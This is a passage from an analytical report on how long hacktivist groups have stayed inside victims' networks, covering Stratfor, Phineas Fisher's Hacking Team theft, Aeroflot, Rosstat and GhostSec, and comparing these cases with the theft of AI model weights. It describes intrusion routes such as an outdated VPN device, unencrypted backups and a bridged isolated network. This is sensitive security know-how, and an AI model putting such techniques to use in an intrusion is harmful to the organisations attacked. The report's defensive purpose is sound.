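Hammond's claim is convincing about how he came to attack Stratfor, but it doesn't explain how he was able to take over the network. The FBI's involvement also makes the case weaker evidence of what hacktivists can do unaided. An informant introduced the attackers to each other and gave them storage, and Stratfor knew about the breach for weeks without removing the attackers. AntiSec's 20 days inside Stratfor are therefore a poor guide to how long it could have hidden from a company that was trying to remove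 it.

### Division of labour, skill and staying power

Much of these groups' strength came from dividing the work. At Stratfor, Hyrriiya found a way in, Hammond expanded that access, another member wrote a program to extract the emails, and others handled the stolen credit cards and publicity. Each volunteer had to do only one part, which mattered because few could have done all of it well.

Their technical skill was uneven. The HBGary intruders relied on common mistakes and a flaw that already had a fix. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Hammond and a few associates knew how to exploit a software flaw that gave access to many servers, and Monsegur tried and failed to learn their method for the FBI. It is unclear from the court records whether the flaw was a zero-day. Either way, the exploit could have worked only against companies that ran that software.

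Some members were persistent. Hammond began attacking organisations in June 2011, within weeks of finishing the supervised release from his earlier hacking sentence, and continued until his arrest nine months later, undeterred by the prospect of prison. But he moved between many victims, and nothing in the court records shows him working undetected for months to reach a single guarded file.

Dividing the work also made the groups easy to infiltrate, because the specialists had to talk to one another and one informant could record them all. A group that recruits more people to move up RAND's attacker levels takes on more of this risk. A hacktivist who works alone, as Phineas Fisher apparently did a few years later, avoids this risk but needs every skill the theft requires.

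## What was Phineas Fisher able to steal, apparently working alone?

An unidentified hacktivist using the name Phineas Fisher broke into two companies that sold spyware to governments, Gamma Group in 2014 and Hacking Team in 2015. The data stolen from Hacking Team included its spyware's source code. Source code is roughly as important to a spyware company as model weights are to an AI company, because the product depends on it and the owner can't take back a stolen copy. The Hacking Team breach is therefore the closest precedent for an ideological thief taking a technology company's most valuable asset. Fisher claims to have carried it out alone, whereas LulzSec and AntiSec divided this kind of work among several people.

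### Gamma Group: 40 gigabytes in August 2014

Gamma, a company based in the United Kingdom, sold FinFisher, spyware that let customers read a target's files, listen to calls and watch through the webcam. In August 2014, a Twitter account posing as Gamma's public relations office began publishing internal documents. Meister's *Gamma FinFisher hacked* quotes a Reddit user with the same name as the Twitter account, who claimed to have broken in "a couple days ago" and copied 40 gigabytes. The data apparently came from a Gamma customer support server.

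The files included price lists, user guides, internal memos, some software code and customers' email addresses. Some of the addresses appeared to belong to the Bosnian and Hungarian intelligence services and the Qatari government, according to ProPublica's *Leaked Docs Show Spyware Used to Snoop on U.S. Computers*. Gamma would not comment, so outsiders had to judge whether the files were real. Bill Marczak, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, noted that several dates in them matched known events, such as the hacking of a Bahraini activist. Some files also had Gamma employees' email addresses in their hidden data.

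The stolen code belonged to FinFly Web, a tool for infecting people who visit a specially prepared website. Raphaël Vinot, a malware researcher, took a quick look and told Meister that it was a test version for showing to new clients, with nothing particularly interesting in it. Gamma also had no zero-day research of its own to lose, because it did not look for such flaws itself and worked with a French supplier, Vupen, according to Vice's *A Hacker Claims to Have Leaked 40GB of Docs*.

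Fisher described this as a quick break-in. The latest date ProPublica found in the files was 2 August, the day the Twitter account first posted, so the intruder probably still had access just before publishing. The dates don't show when that access began.

### Hacking Team: six weeks in 2015

Hacking Team, based in Milan, sold similar spyware to more than 20 government agencies. Researchers had documented its use against journalists and dissidents, and Fisher, who claims to be an "anarchist revolutionary", wanted to put the company out of business. The best evidence of what happened comes from sealed Italian court documents that Vice obtained for *Hacking Team Hacker Phineas Fisher Has Gotten Away With It* (2018).

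The documents date the break-in at Hacking Team to 22 May 2015. On 6 June Fisher got into the computers of the company's two system administrators and copied 290 gigabytes of data. On 21 June Fisher reached the separate network where the programmers kept the source code, and copied it on 4 July. A day later Fisher took over the company's Twitter account and used it to publish everything. The archive came to about 400 gigabytes, or 440 according to Trend Micro's *Hackers-for-Hire Hacked, Exploit Kits Get Updated with Leaked Zero-Day*. It contained emails, contracts, the client list, source code and, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Details How He Infiltrated Hacking Team*, several exploits (attack programs) for zero-days.

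The intrusion lasted more than twice as long as AntiSec's 20 days inside Stratfor, and Fisher was more patient. By the evening of 6 June, Fisher had copied almost three-quarters of the eventual archive, which was already enough for a damaging hack-and-leak, but stayed hidden for another four weeks and got the source code as well.

In a guide published in April 2016, Fisher estimated that the hack took about 100 hours of work, according to Motherboard (2016), Vice's technology site. Spread over six weeks, that is a little more than two hours a day, which someone with a full-time job could manage. The figure seems to cover moving through the network and copying data, but not the research Fisher did beforehand to find a way in.

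### What made this theft harder than HBGary

The intruders at HBGary got in through a common website flaw and reused passwords. Hacking Team had fewer obvious weaknesses. It exposed few systems to the internet and kept its source code on an isolated part of its network, according to CIO, a technology magazine. Fisher decided the easiest option was to look for an unknown flaw in a device that connected the company to the internet, and claims to have found one after two weeks studying how the device worked.

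That device gave Fisher a foothold but not the data. According to Gizmodo, Fisher then found an unencrypted backup containing passwords for an account that controlled the company's main network. Backups often hold the same secrets as the systems they protect, but companies tend to guard backups less carefully. From there, Fisher spied on the administrators, whose work required access to almost everything, and stole one administrator's passwords.

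The source code was on a separate network, which should still have kept it out of reach, but the administrators had connected that network to the commercial one. People who worked there told Vice that the administrators hadn't wanted to go to another floor to manage the programmers' machines. One former employee said that Fisher would never have reached the code without this connection. Isolating a network protects what is on it only as long as nobody connects it to another network, and the people who maintain it have the most reason to do that.

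It is less clear how original Fisher's research was. Fisher called the flaw a zero-day and withheld the details in 2016, saying in the guide that it still had no fix. But according to the court documents, the hacker got in through an out-of-date firewall and remote-access system. Hacking Team had installed a newer one but left the old one running for one or two users. In 2021, Franceschi-Bicchierai reported in *Former LulzSec Hacker Releases VPN Exploit Used to Hack Hacking Team* that SonicWall, the device's maker, said it had fixed the flaw in 2015.

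The two accounts are compatible if SonicWall released its fix after Fisher had broken in and Fisher didn't know about it. A fix may also have existed in May 2015 that Hacking Team had not installed. Darren Martyn, the former LulzSec member, recreated the attack about two minutes after reading Fisher's description of a later attack. Following a description is much easier than finding a flaw, but Martyn also said that the device ran severely outdated code. Fisher's research was therefore well beyond anything in the HBGary hack, though probably easier than finding a flaw in a well-maintained product.

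Hacking Team also made Fisher's work easier. Daniele Milan, its chief operations manager, told investigators that nobody was responsible for updating software and that the company didn't want security to slow down its programmers. Marco Valleri, the former chief technology officer, said the company had neglected internal security in favour of business needs. A former employee said one administrator was playing video games while Fisher watched, and did not notice the intrusion for weeks. Former staff may have wanted to shift blame, but both managers' accounts indicate that the company put other priorities ahead of security.

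The company did worry about theft, but mostly by people it knew. By 13 May, nine days before the break-in, it had hired private investigators to find out whether two former employees had taken company secrets, yet a patient outsider could still reach its source code.

### What the leak did to Hacking Team

Within hours, Hacking Team told its clients to stop using its software immediately, according to Engadget's *How spyware peddler Hacking Team was publicly dismantled* (2015). Somebody also tried to knock some of the sites hosting the archive offline, but the attempt failed and only encouraged more people to share it.

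The documents caused trouble for longer. Journalists used them to expose surveillance in Ecuador, Mexico and Panama, according to Cybersecitalia's *Phineas Fisher, l'hacktivista "anarchico" contro lo spyware*. Yet Hacking Team was still in business in April 2016, and Fisher gave that as a reason for publishing the guide. The founder, David Vincenzetti, eventually sold the company for a symbolic one euro. Some former employees see the theft as the start of its downfall, according to a 2026 Bulgarian account, Dir.bg's *Хакерът Финиъс Фишър, който унижи производителите на шпионски софтуер*. But the sale came years after the leak, so other problems may have contributed.

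Criminals reacted much faster than the market did. IT Security Guru's *Hacking Team leak releases potent Flash 0day into the wild* (2015) reported that a flaw from the archive was circulating online by 8 July, three days after the leak. The flaw was in Flash, which many people then used to play video and animation in their browsers. Trend Micro reported that criminals had added a leaked zero-day to exploit kits, ready-made packages for infecting people who visit a website. Buyers of those kits benefited from Hacking Team's research without having to break into anything. Some of the company's source code also ended up with criminals and government hackers, according to Vice.

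Fisher had no regrets and argued that the real threat was the government hacking tools that remained secret. This argument has some force for the exploits, because a software maker can fix a flaw once it knows about it, whereas Hacking Team profited from keeping flaws open. But until users install the fix, anyone can use the published exploit against them. The argument is weaker for the spyware's source code, because criminals can keep adapting it after the original flaws are fixed.

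### Later thefts and the offer to pay other hackers

In May 2016 Fisher broke into the website of a Catalan police union and published personal details of more than 5,000 officers, along with a 39-minute instructional video. The break-in was technically much closer to the HBGary hack than to the Hacking Team one, because Fisher used a common type of website flaw and freely available software. A few months later Fisher claimed to have taken hundreds of thousands of emails and other files from the AKP, Turkey's ruling party, in support of Rojava, a Kurdish-led region of Syria. Fisher shared the emails with WikiLeaks, which published them after Fisher had asked it not to.

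Fisher's last known target was the Isle of Man branch of Cayman National, an offshore bank. Fisher broke in during 2016 but didn't reveal it until November 2019. The bank then confirmed a breach and said the same hackers had targeted several banks, according to Vice's *Offshore Bank Targeted By Phineas Fisher Confirms it Was Hacked*. Distributed Denial of Secrets, a group that publishes leaked data, released copies of the bank's servers and denied doing the hacking, Tom's Hardware reported. The release was more than two terabytes, about five times the size of the Hacking Team archive. RAND estimates that a frontier model's weights also take up terabytes, so a hacktivist has apparently copied data on that scale before, though the bank may not have been watching for such copying.

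Fisher probably used the same flaw to break into both Hacking Team and the bank, though only because both used the same SonicWall remote-access product. If SonicWall did fix the flaw in 2015, the bank had left it open for months. Much of the skill behind these attacks may therefore have gone into researching that one flaw.

The theft of money is more doubtful than the theft of documents. The Daily Swig's *Offshore bank says hacktivists pwned its systems* reports that Fisher claimed to have stolen money from the bank and given it away. Cayman News Service's *Hacktivists target CNB in Isle of Man* quotes the bank as saying there was "no evidence of financial theft or fraud". Both Fisher and the bank had a stake in being believed, and the bank was still investigating when it made its statement.

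If Fisher's account is right, theft paid for the activism. According to Dir.bg, Fisher told the activist Freddy Martinez that illegal income freed up time for useful work and that the surplus went to other people. At least $10,000 in bitcoin reportedly went to Rojava. A hacktivist with an income from crime can work on one target for weeks without a salary or a sponsor, which removes one of the usual limits on volunteers. Fisher also kept quiet about the bank for three years, which is just as unusual for a hacktivist and suggests that Fisher could forgo publicity when secrecy was more useful.

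When finally announcing the bank theft, Fisher also offered up to $100,000 to other hacktivists whose break-ins exposed documents of public interest. The suggested targets included mining companies in South America, the oil services company Halliburton and the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group, according to Vice's *Phineas Fisher Offers $100,000 Bounty for Hacks Against Banks and Oil Companies*. In 2020 Fisher claimed to have paid $10,000 to someone who had leaked emails from the Chilean military.

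One claimed payment, at a tenth of the maximum, is weak evidence that the method spread. Some hackers may have followed Fisher's example without asking for money, because accepting a payment creates a trail. Vice also credited Fisher with inspiring a new generation of vigilante hackers. But Fisher had been publishing detailed guides since 2014, and readers can learn known techniques from a guide more easily than they can acquire the ability to find a new flaw or the patience to stay hidden for six weeks. None of Fisher's imitators is known to have taken a technology company's main asset in the same way.

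### Was Phineas Fisher one person?

Italian investigators never found out who broke into Hacking Team. Their best lead was the bitcoin used to pay for a server in the attack, which led them to an American who said he had never heard of the company. The FBI searched his home and took his computers, according to Vice's *Italian Prosecutor Makes Request to Close Hacking Team Investigation*. Fisher later said the bitcoin was stolen from a website where the man had bought it, and backed this up with details that matched the sealed court documents. The website's founder couldn't confirm the theft but thought it would explain what had happened.

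Vincenzetti blamed five former employees, a serious alternative to Fisher's account because people who had worked on the spyware would have known where to find the code. The prosecutor asked to close the case in December 2017. Guido Landi, one of the five, shared the request with the Associated Press, which reported it in *Italian prosecutors seek to shelve Hacking Team breach case*. A judge agreed in July 2018 and called the accusation "completely groundless". She also concluded that someone inside Hacking Team had connected to the network of one accused man's new company the day after the attack, in a clumsy attempt to create evidence against him. She described the motives for the theft as political and ideological. The ruling makes it much more likely that an outsider carried it out.

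In 2016 Motherboard warned that it could not verify the details of Fisher's story. Two years later, the court documents confirmed some details, including that the intrusion lasted six weeks, that it began with a remote-access device and that Fisher went through the administrators to reach the code. The documents do not establish how many people took part.

The investigators suspected "an organization" because the hacker had avoided identification so methodically. That is weak evidence of a group, because one careful person can use the anonymity network, rented servers and stolen bitcoin that Fisher relied on. NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE) treats the question as unresolved in *The Hacking Team Hack (2015)*.

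Others suspect that a state was involved. The technology journalist Joseph Menn has accused Fisher of being a Russian agent, which Fisher strongly denies. Cybersecitalia found no evidence for theories involving a group or an intelligence service. Fisher's denials are weak evidence, because Fisher admits to mixing disinformation into every personal detail. As of July 2026, nobody had identified the hacker, according to SC Media's *The enduring mystery of hacker Phineas Fisher*.

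No informant has surfaced in more than a decade, which fits one person better than a large group, given how quickly the FBI turned a member of LulzSec into an informant. It would also fit a disciplined pair or a spy agency. If a state did help, it most likely supplied the flaw in the remote-access device, since Fisher's word is the only evidence of who found it. The later steps relied on an unprotected backup, inattentive administrators and a careless link between two networks, none of which took a government's resources to exploit.

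A skilled person could therefore probably have carried out the Hacking Team theft alone, even if Fisher did not. Six weeks is also long enough to show that one intruder can keep access while learning an unfamiliar network. But Fisher had to deceive only two administrators, at a company where nobody was in charge of updating software. One person would find it much harder to hide at a company whose staff watched for unusual activity around the clock, especially with only a couple of hours a day to spare.

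## What did the leaks from Russian organisations after 2022 show about hacktivists' staying power?

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, hackers broke into dozens of Russian organisations and published their internal files. Most of these leaks are weak evidence of staying power, because even a short break-in can produce a very large archive. A few longer intrusions are better evidence, especially those by the Belarusian Cyber Partisans and Silent Crow, who claim to have spent months inside the airline Aeroflot and the statistics agency Rosstat.

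### The wave of leaks in 2022

Most of the stolen files reached the public through Distributed Denial of Secrets (DDoSecrets), which had earlier released Phineas Fisher's bank data. By 22 April 2022 it had published about 30 datasets from Russian organisations, according to The Intercept (2022), whose reporter also advises DDoSecrets. The datasets he listed, including those from two Belarusian companies, total about 7.2 terabytes, most of it emails.

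| Victim | Activity | Data published | Claimed source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roskomnadzor, Bashkortostan branch | Media censorship | 817 GB | None given |
| VGTRK | State television and radio | 786 GB | Network Battalion 65 |
| Gazprom Linde Engineering | Gas plant design | 728 GB | None given |
| Continent Express | Travel agency | 399 GB | Network Battalion 65 |
| Tendertech | Processing of financial documents | 160 GB | None given |
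| Central bank (alleged) | Banking | 22.5 GB | The Black Rabbit World |

Most of the people who supplied the data were anonymous, and many identified with the Anonymous movement. Anyone can use that name, so nobody knows how many separate groups took part. Network Battalion 65 (NB65) was easier to follow because it boasted about its break-ins on Twitter. According to *Ransomware*, a catalogue by the security company WatchGuard, NB65 called itself Ukrainian and had at least 20 victims, all in Russia.

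Thalen reported in *Hackers steal 900K emails from Russia’s largest state-owned media corporation* that the VGTRK leak held more than 900,000 emails from over 20 years. That span doesn't show how long the intruders had access, because someone who reaches a mail server for an afternoon can copy everything stored on it. The leaked Roskomnadzor files ran up to 5 March 2022, according to Schneier (2022) in *Leak of Russian Censorship Data*, and DDoSecrets published them within days. The intruder therefore had access until shortly before publication, but the dates don't show when it began.

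Some of the victims were probably easy to break into. Three sources, including NB65, took data from Gazregion, a gas pipeline builder, at roughly the same time. Unless they shared a way in, they are unlikely to have all succeeded against a well-defended company.

In The Moscow Times' *Hacker Attacks on Russia Gain Attention but Cause Little Damage* (2022), Dennis-Kenji Kipker, an IT security expert at the University of Bremen, called the hacking campaign against Russia a policy of "1,000 pinpricks" and questioned whether the attackers could sustain it. He was right about many of them, since the low-level attackers studied by Vu and co-authors quickly lost interest. But a few small groups were still breaking into Russian organisations more than four years later.

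### How DDoSecrets handled the data

Emma Best, an American journalist, founded DDoSecrets in 2018 with an anonymous partner. Its members review files that others send them, decide whether publication is in the public interest, and distribute the files to the public or to selected journalists. They don't hack anyone themselves. Before the end of 2022, they had published 58 Russian datasets on an annual budget of about $24,000, according to The Record's *How DDoSecrets built the go-to home for Russian leaks*.

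DDoSecrets stored and publicised the files, so hackers could move on to the next victim without the storage problem that had slowed AntiSec after the Stratfor theft. But The Intercept noted that very few journalists had reported on the Russian leaks, partly because the files were in Russian and hard to search.

DDoSecrets also limited what it released. It gave emails from the Russian Orthodox Church's charity wing only to journalists and researchers, because the emails might contain private information. It declined to publish leaks from Ukraine that it judged likely to come from state-sponsored hackers. With the Russian data, it warned readers about possible forgeries and false identities.

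False identities make it harder to judge what volunteers can do. Guccifer 2.0, who claimed to be a lone hacker when leaking Democratic Party emails in 2016, was a persona created by Russian military intelligence. Likewise, a genuine archive from an anonymous source can prove that someone stole data from a Russian company without proving that the thief was a hacktivist.

### The Belarusian Cyber Partisans

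The Cyber Partisans have a longer and better-documented history. They formed in 2020, during the protests against Alexander Lukashenko's disputed re-election as president of Belarus. The founders were a handful of technology workers who had to learn hacking from scratch, according to The Record. Good Authority, a political science site, reported that the group said it had grown from 15 members in late 2021 to 30 in early 2022, but that only a handful carried out the intrusions. The others did supporting work such as registering online accounts, or helped protesters communicate securely.

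The Cyber Partisans broke into networks and avoided notice while they gathered information, according to CEPA, an American think tank. Ukraine's IT Army instead organised thousands of volunteers to flood Russian websites with traffic.

An early leak by the Belarus Cyber Partisans, in September 2020, exposed police officers. DFRLab's *Lukashenka's regime confused about Belarus Cyber Partisans' activity* (2020) reported that the Interior Ministry's spokeswoman said the list was four years old and had done no harm. By objecting to its age, she implied that the list was real. The group went on to copy databases from government agencies. Gallagher's *Belarus's New Revolutionaries* (2023) reported that ByPol, an opposition organisation of former security officers, has used stolen state data to check whether people who approach it are government spies. The data was evidently useful, but that doesn't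 show that the group kept its access, because a database can remain useful for years after an intruder has copied it once and left.

The group also claims to have stayed inside several networks for long periods. It says it kept access to Roskomnadzor's databases for months, according to Euromaidan Press' *Inside Belarus Cyber Partisans who derail Putin's Kyiv in three days war* (2025). Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Russia's statistics agency confirms cyberattack claimed by Belarusian and Ukrainian hackers* that the group said in October 2026 that it had entered Moscow's healthcare network in 2023 and gained administrator rights. If so, it kept that intrusion secret for about three years, as Fisher did with Cayman National.

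Pascal Geenens of the security company Radware told New Eastern Europe (2025) that the group had become one of the most sophisticated hacktivist groups in Eastern Europe. But the evidence that it spent long periods inside Roskomnadzor and the Moscow network is still largely the group's own account.

### Aeroflot: was it a year or two months?

Silent Crow opened its Telegram channel on 25 December 2024, according to The Independent's *Who is Silent Crow?*. Weeks later it claimed to have stolen data from Rosreestr, Russia's property registry, and published about 82,000 rows. Rosreestr denied any leak, but the news outlet Agentstvo checked the details of 15 people at random and found them authentic, according to The Insider's *Hackers say they stole 23 terabytes from Russia's state statistics agency*.

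On 28 July 2025, Silent Crow and the Cyber Partisans attacked Aeroflot, Russia's largest airline. The Prosecutor General's Office confirmed that a cyberattack had caused the disruption. Other details come from the attackers' claims, which Meduza reported in *Assessing Aeroflot’s aftermath* (2025), and from independent reporting. The fullest independent account is an investigation by the Russian outlet The Bell, which Meduza summarised in *How Ukrainian and Belarusian hackers wreaked havoc on Russia’s flagship airline* (2025).

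| | Attackers' claim | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time inside | About a year | They lost their access to a contractor's network in January 2025, after their presence there came to light, and returned in May |
| Destruction | 7,000 servers | The Bell reported a wiping operation aimed at about 10,000 workstations |
| Data taken | 22 terabytes | The attackers published internal files and more than 3 gigabytes of other data; the regulator had "no confirmation" of a leak |
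| Recovery | Weeks or months | Aeroflot cancelled 108 flights on the first day and said its schedule was stable on the second; staff did some tasks by hand for months |

The contractor was Bakka Soft, a small company that worked on Aeroflot's apps. If The Bell is right, the attackers' final uninterrupted stay lasted eight to twelve weeks, from some time in May to 28 July. Their claim of a year may cover the whole operation, including the months after their removal. The Bell relied on people familiar with the forensic findings, and The Record could not verify The Bell's report, according to *Russia flagship airline hacked through little-known vendor*.

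Eight weeks would still be longer than Fisher's six at Hacking Team. The attackers also came back after losing their access, whereas an opportunistic group would probably have chosen another victim. They might have been able to stay longer, because they ended the intrusion themselves by wiping machines. The Cyber Partisans' spokeswoman, Yuliana Shemetovets, said the main aim was to wreck everything, not to steal data.

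The claim of 22 terabytes is harder to judge because the 3 gigabytes are only about 0.01% of that amount. When the regulator cast doubt on a leak, the Cyber Partisans posted what appeared to be the chief executive's flights from April 2024 to June 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Hackers Claim to Publish Aeroflot CEO's Flight History After Cyberattack* (2025). Such samples suggest that the attackers reached sensitive systems, but don't show how much they copied. Two months would have been long enough to copy 22 terabytes, which takes about 20 days at 100 megabits per second.

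At least one of the attackers' claims appears to be false. They said they had broken into platforms including Sabre, a travel booking system, but Sabre said Aeroflot doesn't use it, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian Airline Hit by IT Outage, Pro-Ukraine Hackers Take Credit* (2025).

### Source code from Mikord and death records from Rosstat

In December 2025 unidentified hackers gave the human rights project Get Lost a large archive from Mikord, a developer of Russia's new military register. They had reportedly been inside the company's systems for several months and had taken source code, technical documents and correspondence, according to The Insider's *Hackers breach developer of Russia's unified military registry system*. The investigative outlet IStories confirmed that the material was authentic. Its article *What We Learned from a Hacker Attack on the Russian Military Registry*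 (2025) uses the leak to trace at least 377.5 million rubles (about $5 million) in payments to Mikord for work on the register.

This theft is the most like Fisher's, because the hackers took a software developer's source code. The code's authenticity is good evidence that they gained access to it, but not that they needed months to do so.

The largest case of 2026 was the attack on Rosstat. On the night of 31 October, Silent Crow and the Cyber Partisans defaced the agency's websites and said they had destroyed many of its servers. They claimed to have entered the network six months earlier, spent four months quietly expanding their access, and reached about 25,000 computers and other devices. Rosstat acknowledged attacks from 29 October to 1 November. It later reported disruption to some services and extended deadlines for submitting data, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Hackers claim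 leaked Russian data reveals up to 450,000 war-related deaths* (2026). But it denied that anyone had taken protected information.

Journalists who received the data found strong evidence against that denial. Mediazona, an independent Russian outlet, found 95.1% of the soldiers on its own list of the dead among the 11,658,178 death records it worked with, according to LB.ua's *Медіазона": на війні в Україні загинули щонайменше 700 тисяч російських військових* (2026). The list included names that Mediazona had not yet published, according to UNN's *Russia's losses in the war may have reached 720,000* (2026), so a forger could hardly have known to include them.

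According to 24 Kanal's *Хакери викрали дані про реальні втрати Росії у війні проти України* (2026), Bloomberg couldn't fully authenticate the database but found no signs of forgery, and the totals for 2021 and 2022 nearly matched Rosstat's official figures. The records contained at least 490,000 Russian military deaths, which Russia treats as a state secret. The theft is therefore well established, even though Rosstat has not admitted it.

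The records also give some support to the claim that the hackers had access for six months. One batch ended in August 2026 and a newer one on 29 September, a month before the first attack that Rosstat acknowledged. If the hackers had copied everything during the final four days, they would probably have had records from October too. But the agency may receive its data with a delay, so the dates can't confirm the claim.

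The death records also don't confirm the size of the theft. Silent Crow claimed 23 terabytes and the Cyber Partisans claimed more than 10, according to UNN's *Rosstat suffered a large-scale cyberattack*. The two batches held about 45 million records. At one kilobyte each, they would take up about 45 gigabytes, less than 1% of either figure.

### Why were these groups able to stay?

Weak defences were part of the reason, even at organisations with plenty of money. Aeroflot spent 858.8 million rubles ($10.8 million) on cybersecurity in 2024, but split responsibility for it between two departments with separate budgets and contractors. The Cyber Partisans said the director hadn't changed his password since 2022 and that the airline still used Windows XP, which dates from 2001. Aeroflot also lacked two-factor authentication, according to SC Media's *More details on breach of Russian airline Aeroflot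 emerge*. After the January discovery, it did little to tighten security around its contractors.

Some other victims were also suppliers or branches of larger organisations. Mikord was a contractor, and the Roskomnadzor files published in 2022 came from a regional office. Silent Crow reached Rostelecom's customer data through a contractor. Rosstat may be an exception, since the attackers said its security was better than Aeroflot's.

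The large number of volunteers helps explain why so many Russian companies had their email stolen and leaked in 2022. It explains the long intrusions less well, because the Cyber Partisans relied on only a handful of intruders.

Sympathetic employees may have helped in some cases, but the Aeroflot attackers don't seem to have needed one. The Bell reported that they got in through Bakka Soft's network and the Cyber Partisans said it was through an old password, and both could be true.

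Criminals' tools saved the hackers some work. In February 2022 the ransomware gang Conti declared its support for Russia, and a Ukrainian researcher who had hacked the gang leaked its source code. NB65 then attacked Russian organisations with ransomware whose code was 66% Conti's, according to Malwarebytes' *Conti ransomware offshoot targets Russian organizations* (2022). NB65 told reporters that it modified the program for each victim, according to TechRadar's *Leaked Conti ransomware used to attack Russian targets*. Ransomware does its damage after a break-in, so Conti's code made NB65 more destructive but no better at breaking in or staying hidden.

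The groups were also largely out of reach of the police who wanted to catch them. Most of the Cyber Partisans live outside Belarus. Shemetovets was already living in New York when she became the group's spokeswoman, and she uses her real name, according to TRT World's *How I became the spokesperson for a secretive Belarusian ‘hacktivist’ group* (2022). Russia's Supreme Court banned both groups as extremist on 21 July 2026, and they attacked Rosstat just over three months later. The FBI could reach LulzSec, and it turned one of the group's founders into an informant within weeks.

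### Did Ukrainian intelligence help?

No public evidence shows that Ukraine's government directed or equipped either group, but it had reasons to. In *How the Belarusian Cyber Partisans are fighting a digital war*, Shemetovets told The Record that helping Ukraine win was the first step towards liberating Belarus. Ukrainian military intelligence has reportedly carried out a similar operation against Filanco, an internet provider for Russian security agencies. UNN reported that the operation disabled thousands of servers and destroyed hundreds of terabytes of data.

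The Independent reported in July 2025 that Kyiv had not commented on the suspicion that it backed Silent Crow. Anton Gorelkin, a Russian lawmaker, said he did not rule out that the hackers served unfriendly states. Journalists at the investigative project Sistema described both groups as professional IT workers and noted that security reports contained no proof of links to any state, according to Radio Svoboda's *В РФ запретили две группировки хакеров, взломавших "Аэрофлот"* (2026). The lack of proof is only modest evidence that the groups had no state help, because an intelligence service could pass on a password or a zero-day without leaving a trace.

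The Cyber Partisans' earlier work is better evidence of what activists can do without a state's help. They leaked police data in 2020, before the full-scale invasion gave Ukraine its strongest reason to help them. CEPA also reported that early wartime talks with Ukrainian hackers had led to no serious cooperation, though this referred to the IT Army, not the intelligence services. Silent Crow has no comparable history, and nobody has publicly identified its members. The two groups may therefore be less capable alone than the Aeroflot and Rosstat intrusions suggest.

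### Could they do the same to an American company?

The Cyber Partisans' safety from arrest depends on whom they attack. American police have little reason to help Belarus arrest people for exposing its security forces. But if the group stole from an American company, the FBI could arrest members in the United States and ask allied governments to arrest the rest. LulzSec's members faced courts in three countries. Hacktivists living in Russia could attack an American company more safely, since Moscow is unlikely to hand them over for it.

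Hacktivists may not need a safe haven, since Fisher had no obvious protection and is still unidentified. But a haven matters more to a group than to one careful person, because a single arrest could end the group's campaign. With protection from arrest, a group can survive the exposure of a member, learn from a failed operation and try again.

Activists who object to an AI company may not share the Cyber Partisans' motivation either. The Cyber Partisans oppose a government that has driven many Belarusians into exile, and activists who return risk prison, so members have had a personal reason to keep going for six years. Opponents of an AI company might care just as much, but they would have to keep going at far greater legal risk.

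The intruders could also look for weaknesses across Russian ministries, state companies and suppliers, and a leak from almost any of these would have been embarrassing. At Aeroflot they got a second chance because the airline did so little after the first discovery. If Aeroflot had cut off the contractor's access in January, replaced old passwords and searched its own network, it might have stopped the intruders six months before they disrupted flights.

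## Did GhostSec's move into ransomware make it more capable?

GhostSec, a hacktivist group that grew out of Anonymous, ran a ransomware business from October 2023 to May 2024. The business brought in money and criminal partners, but there is little evidence that it made GhostSec better at breaking into networks or staying inside them. Other hacktivists could still use money from crime to become more capable quickly. They could buy passwords, rent malware or pay somebody more skilled, rather than learn hacking from scratch as the founders of the Cyber Partisans had to.

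### From Islamic State websites to industrial equipment

GhostSec became known in 2015 for attacking Islamic State's online propaganda. Anonymous had announced a campaign against Islamic State in August 2014, but the campaign attracted little support until the following year, according to the German broadcaster DW. In August 2015, Islamic State's hackers said that GhostSec and Anonymous had "hacked nothing". Later that month, GhostSec claimed to have shut down more than 130 websites, 1,300 YouTube videos and about 59,000 Twitter accounts, according to TheBlaze's *Hacking Group Issues Warning to Islamic State* (2015).

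The taunt was partly fair. According to SC Magazine, GhostSec's members got the Twitter accounts removed by reporting them to Twitter, which anyone can do. They attacked websites with floods of traffic and password guessing. They did get into at least one Islamic State site and replaced it with an advertisement for Prozac, according to Red Hot Cyber's *RHC GhostSec interview* (2025). Almost all of this activity was disruption.

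GhostSec split in November 2015. Two leading members, DigitaShadow and Mikro, set up Ghost Security Group, which renounced clearly illegal hacking. Mic's *Anonymous Divided* reports that two others, Wauchula and TorReaper, restored the original website and rebuilt the group under its old name. The BBC reported that the two sides disagreed about illegal hacks and about working with governments. The people who launched a ransomware service eight years later may therefore have had little to do with the 2015 campaign, which makes it hard to compare the group's skill before and after.

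GhostSec later turned to industrial equipment. In July 2022 it claimed to have caused a fire and stopped production at Russia's Gysinoozerskaya power plant, and in 2023 it claimed to have attacked Israeli industrial systems. These claims are weak evidence of skill because they come from the group itself. In 2025 GhostSec told Red Hot Cyber that most such devices were "easy to find and even easier to access". If so, GhostSec was probably exploiting the same kind of poorly protected connections as the pro-Russian groups in the American advisory of December 2025.

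### The Five Families and GhostLocker

The security company Rapid7's *From Ideology to Financial Gain* (2025) reports that GhostSec announced a partnership with Stormous, an established ransomware gang, in July 2023, and that the two claimed to have extorted three Cuban ministries. A month later they joined ThreatSec, Blackforums and SiegedSec in an alliance called the Five Families. The alliance tried to extort a Brazilian company, Alfa Comercial, and the operators of the Cuban president's website.

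GhostSec launched GhostLocker that October as ransomware-as-a-service, renting the software to outside hackers, called affiliates, who carried out the attacks. Stormous said within days that it would use GhostLocker alongside its own program.

Cisco's threat research team, Talos, analysed the second version in 2024. The program copied Word and Excel files to the operators' server before locking them on the victim's machine. The operators could then demand money both for unlocking the files and for keeping them private, which is known as double extortion. Affiliates could follow their attacks and earnings on a control panel. Talos also found two GhostSec tools for attacking websites, a scanner and a program aimed at WordPress sites. Both contained placeholders for features GhostSec had not yet written.

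Talos listed victims in 17 countries, including Cuba, Brazil, Israel, India and Vietnam. But it compiled the list from the groups' Telegram posts and the Stormous leak site, so it shows only what the groups claimed. Neither Talos nor Rapid7 independently confirmed any of the ransomware victims. The real number is probably above zero, since GhostSec's leader later admitted that affiliates had attacked schools or universities.

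The leak site would be a poor measure of GhostSec's break-ins even if every listing were genuine. In February 2024, GhostSec and Stormous started a joint service, STMX_GhostLocker, with a paid version, a free version and an option for people who only wanted to sell or publish data. So some of the data on the site could have come from thefts that neither group took part in.

### Did GhostSec really give up crime?

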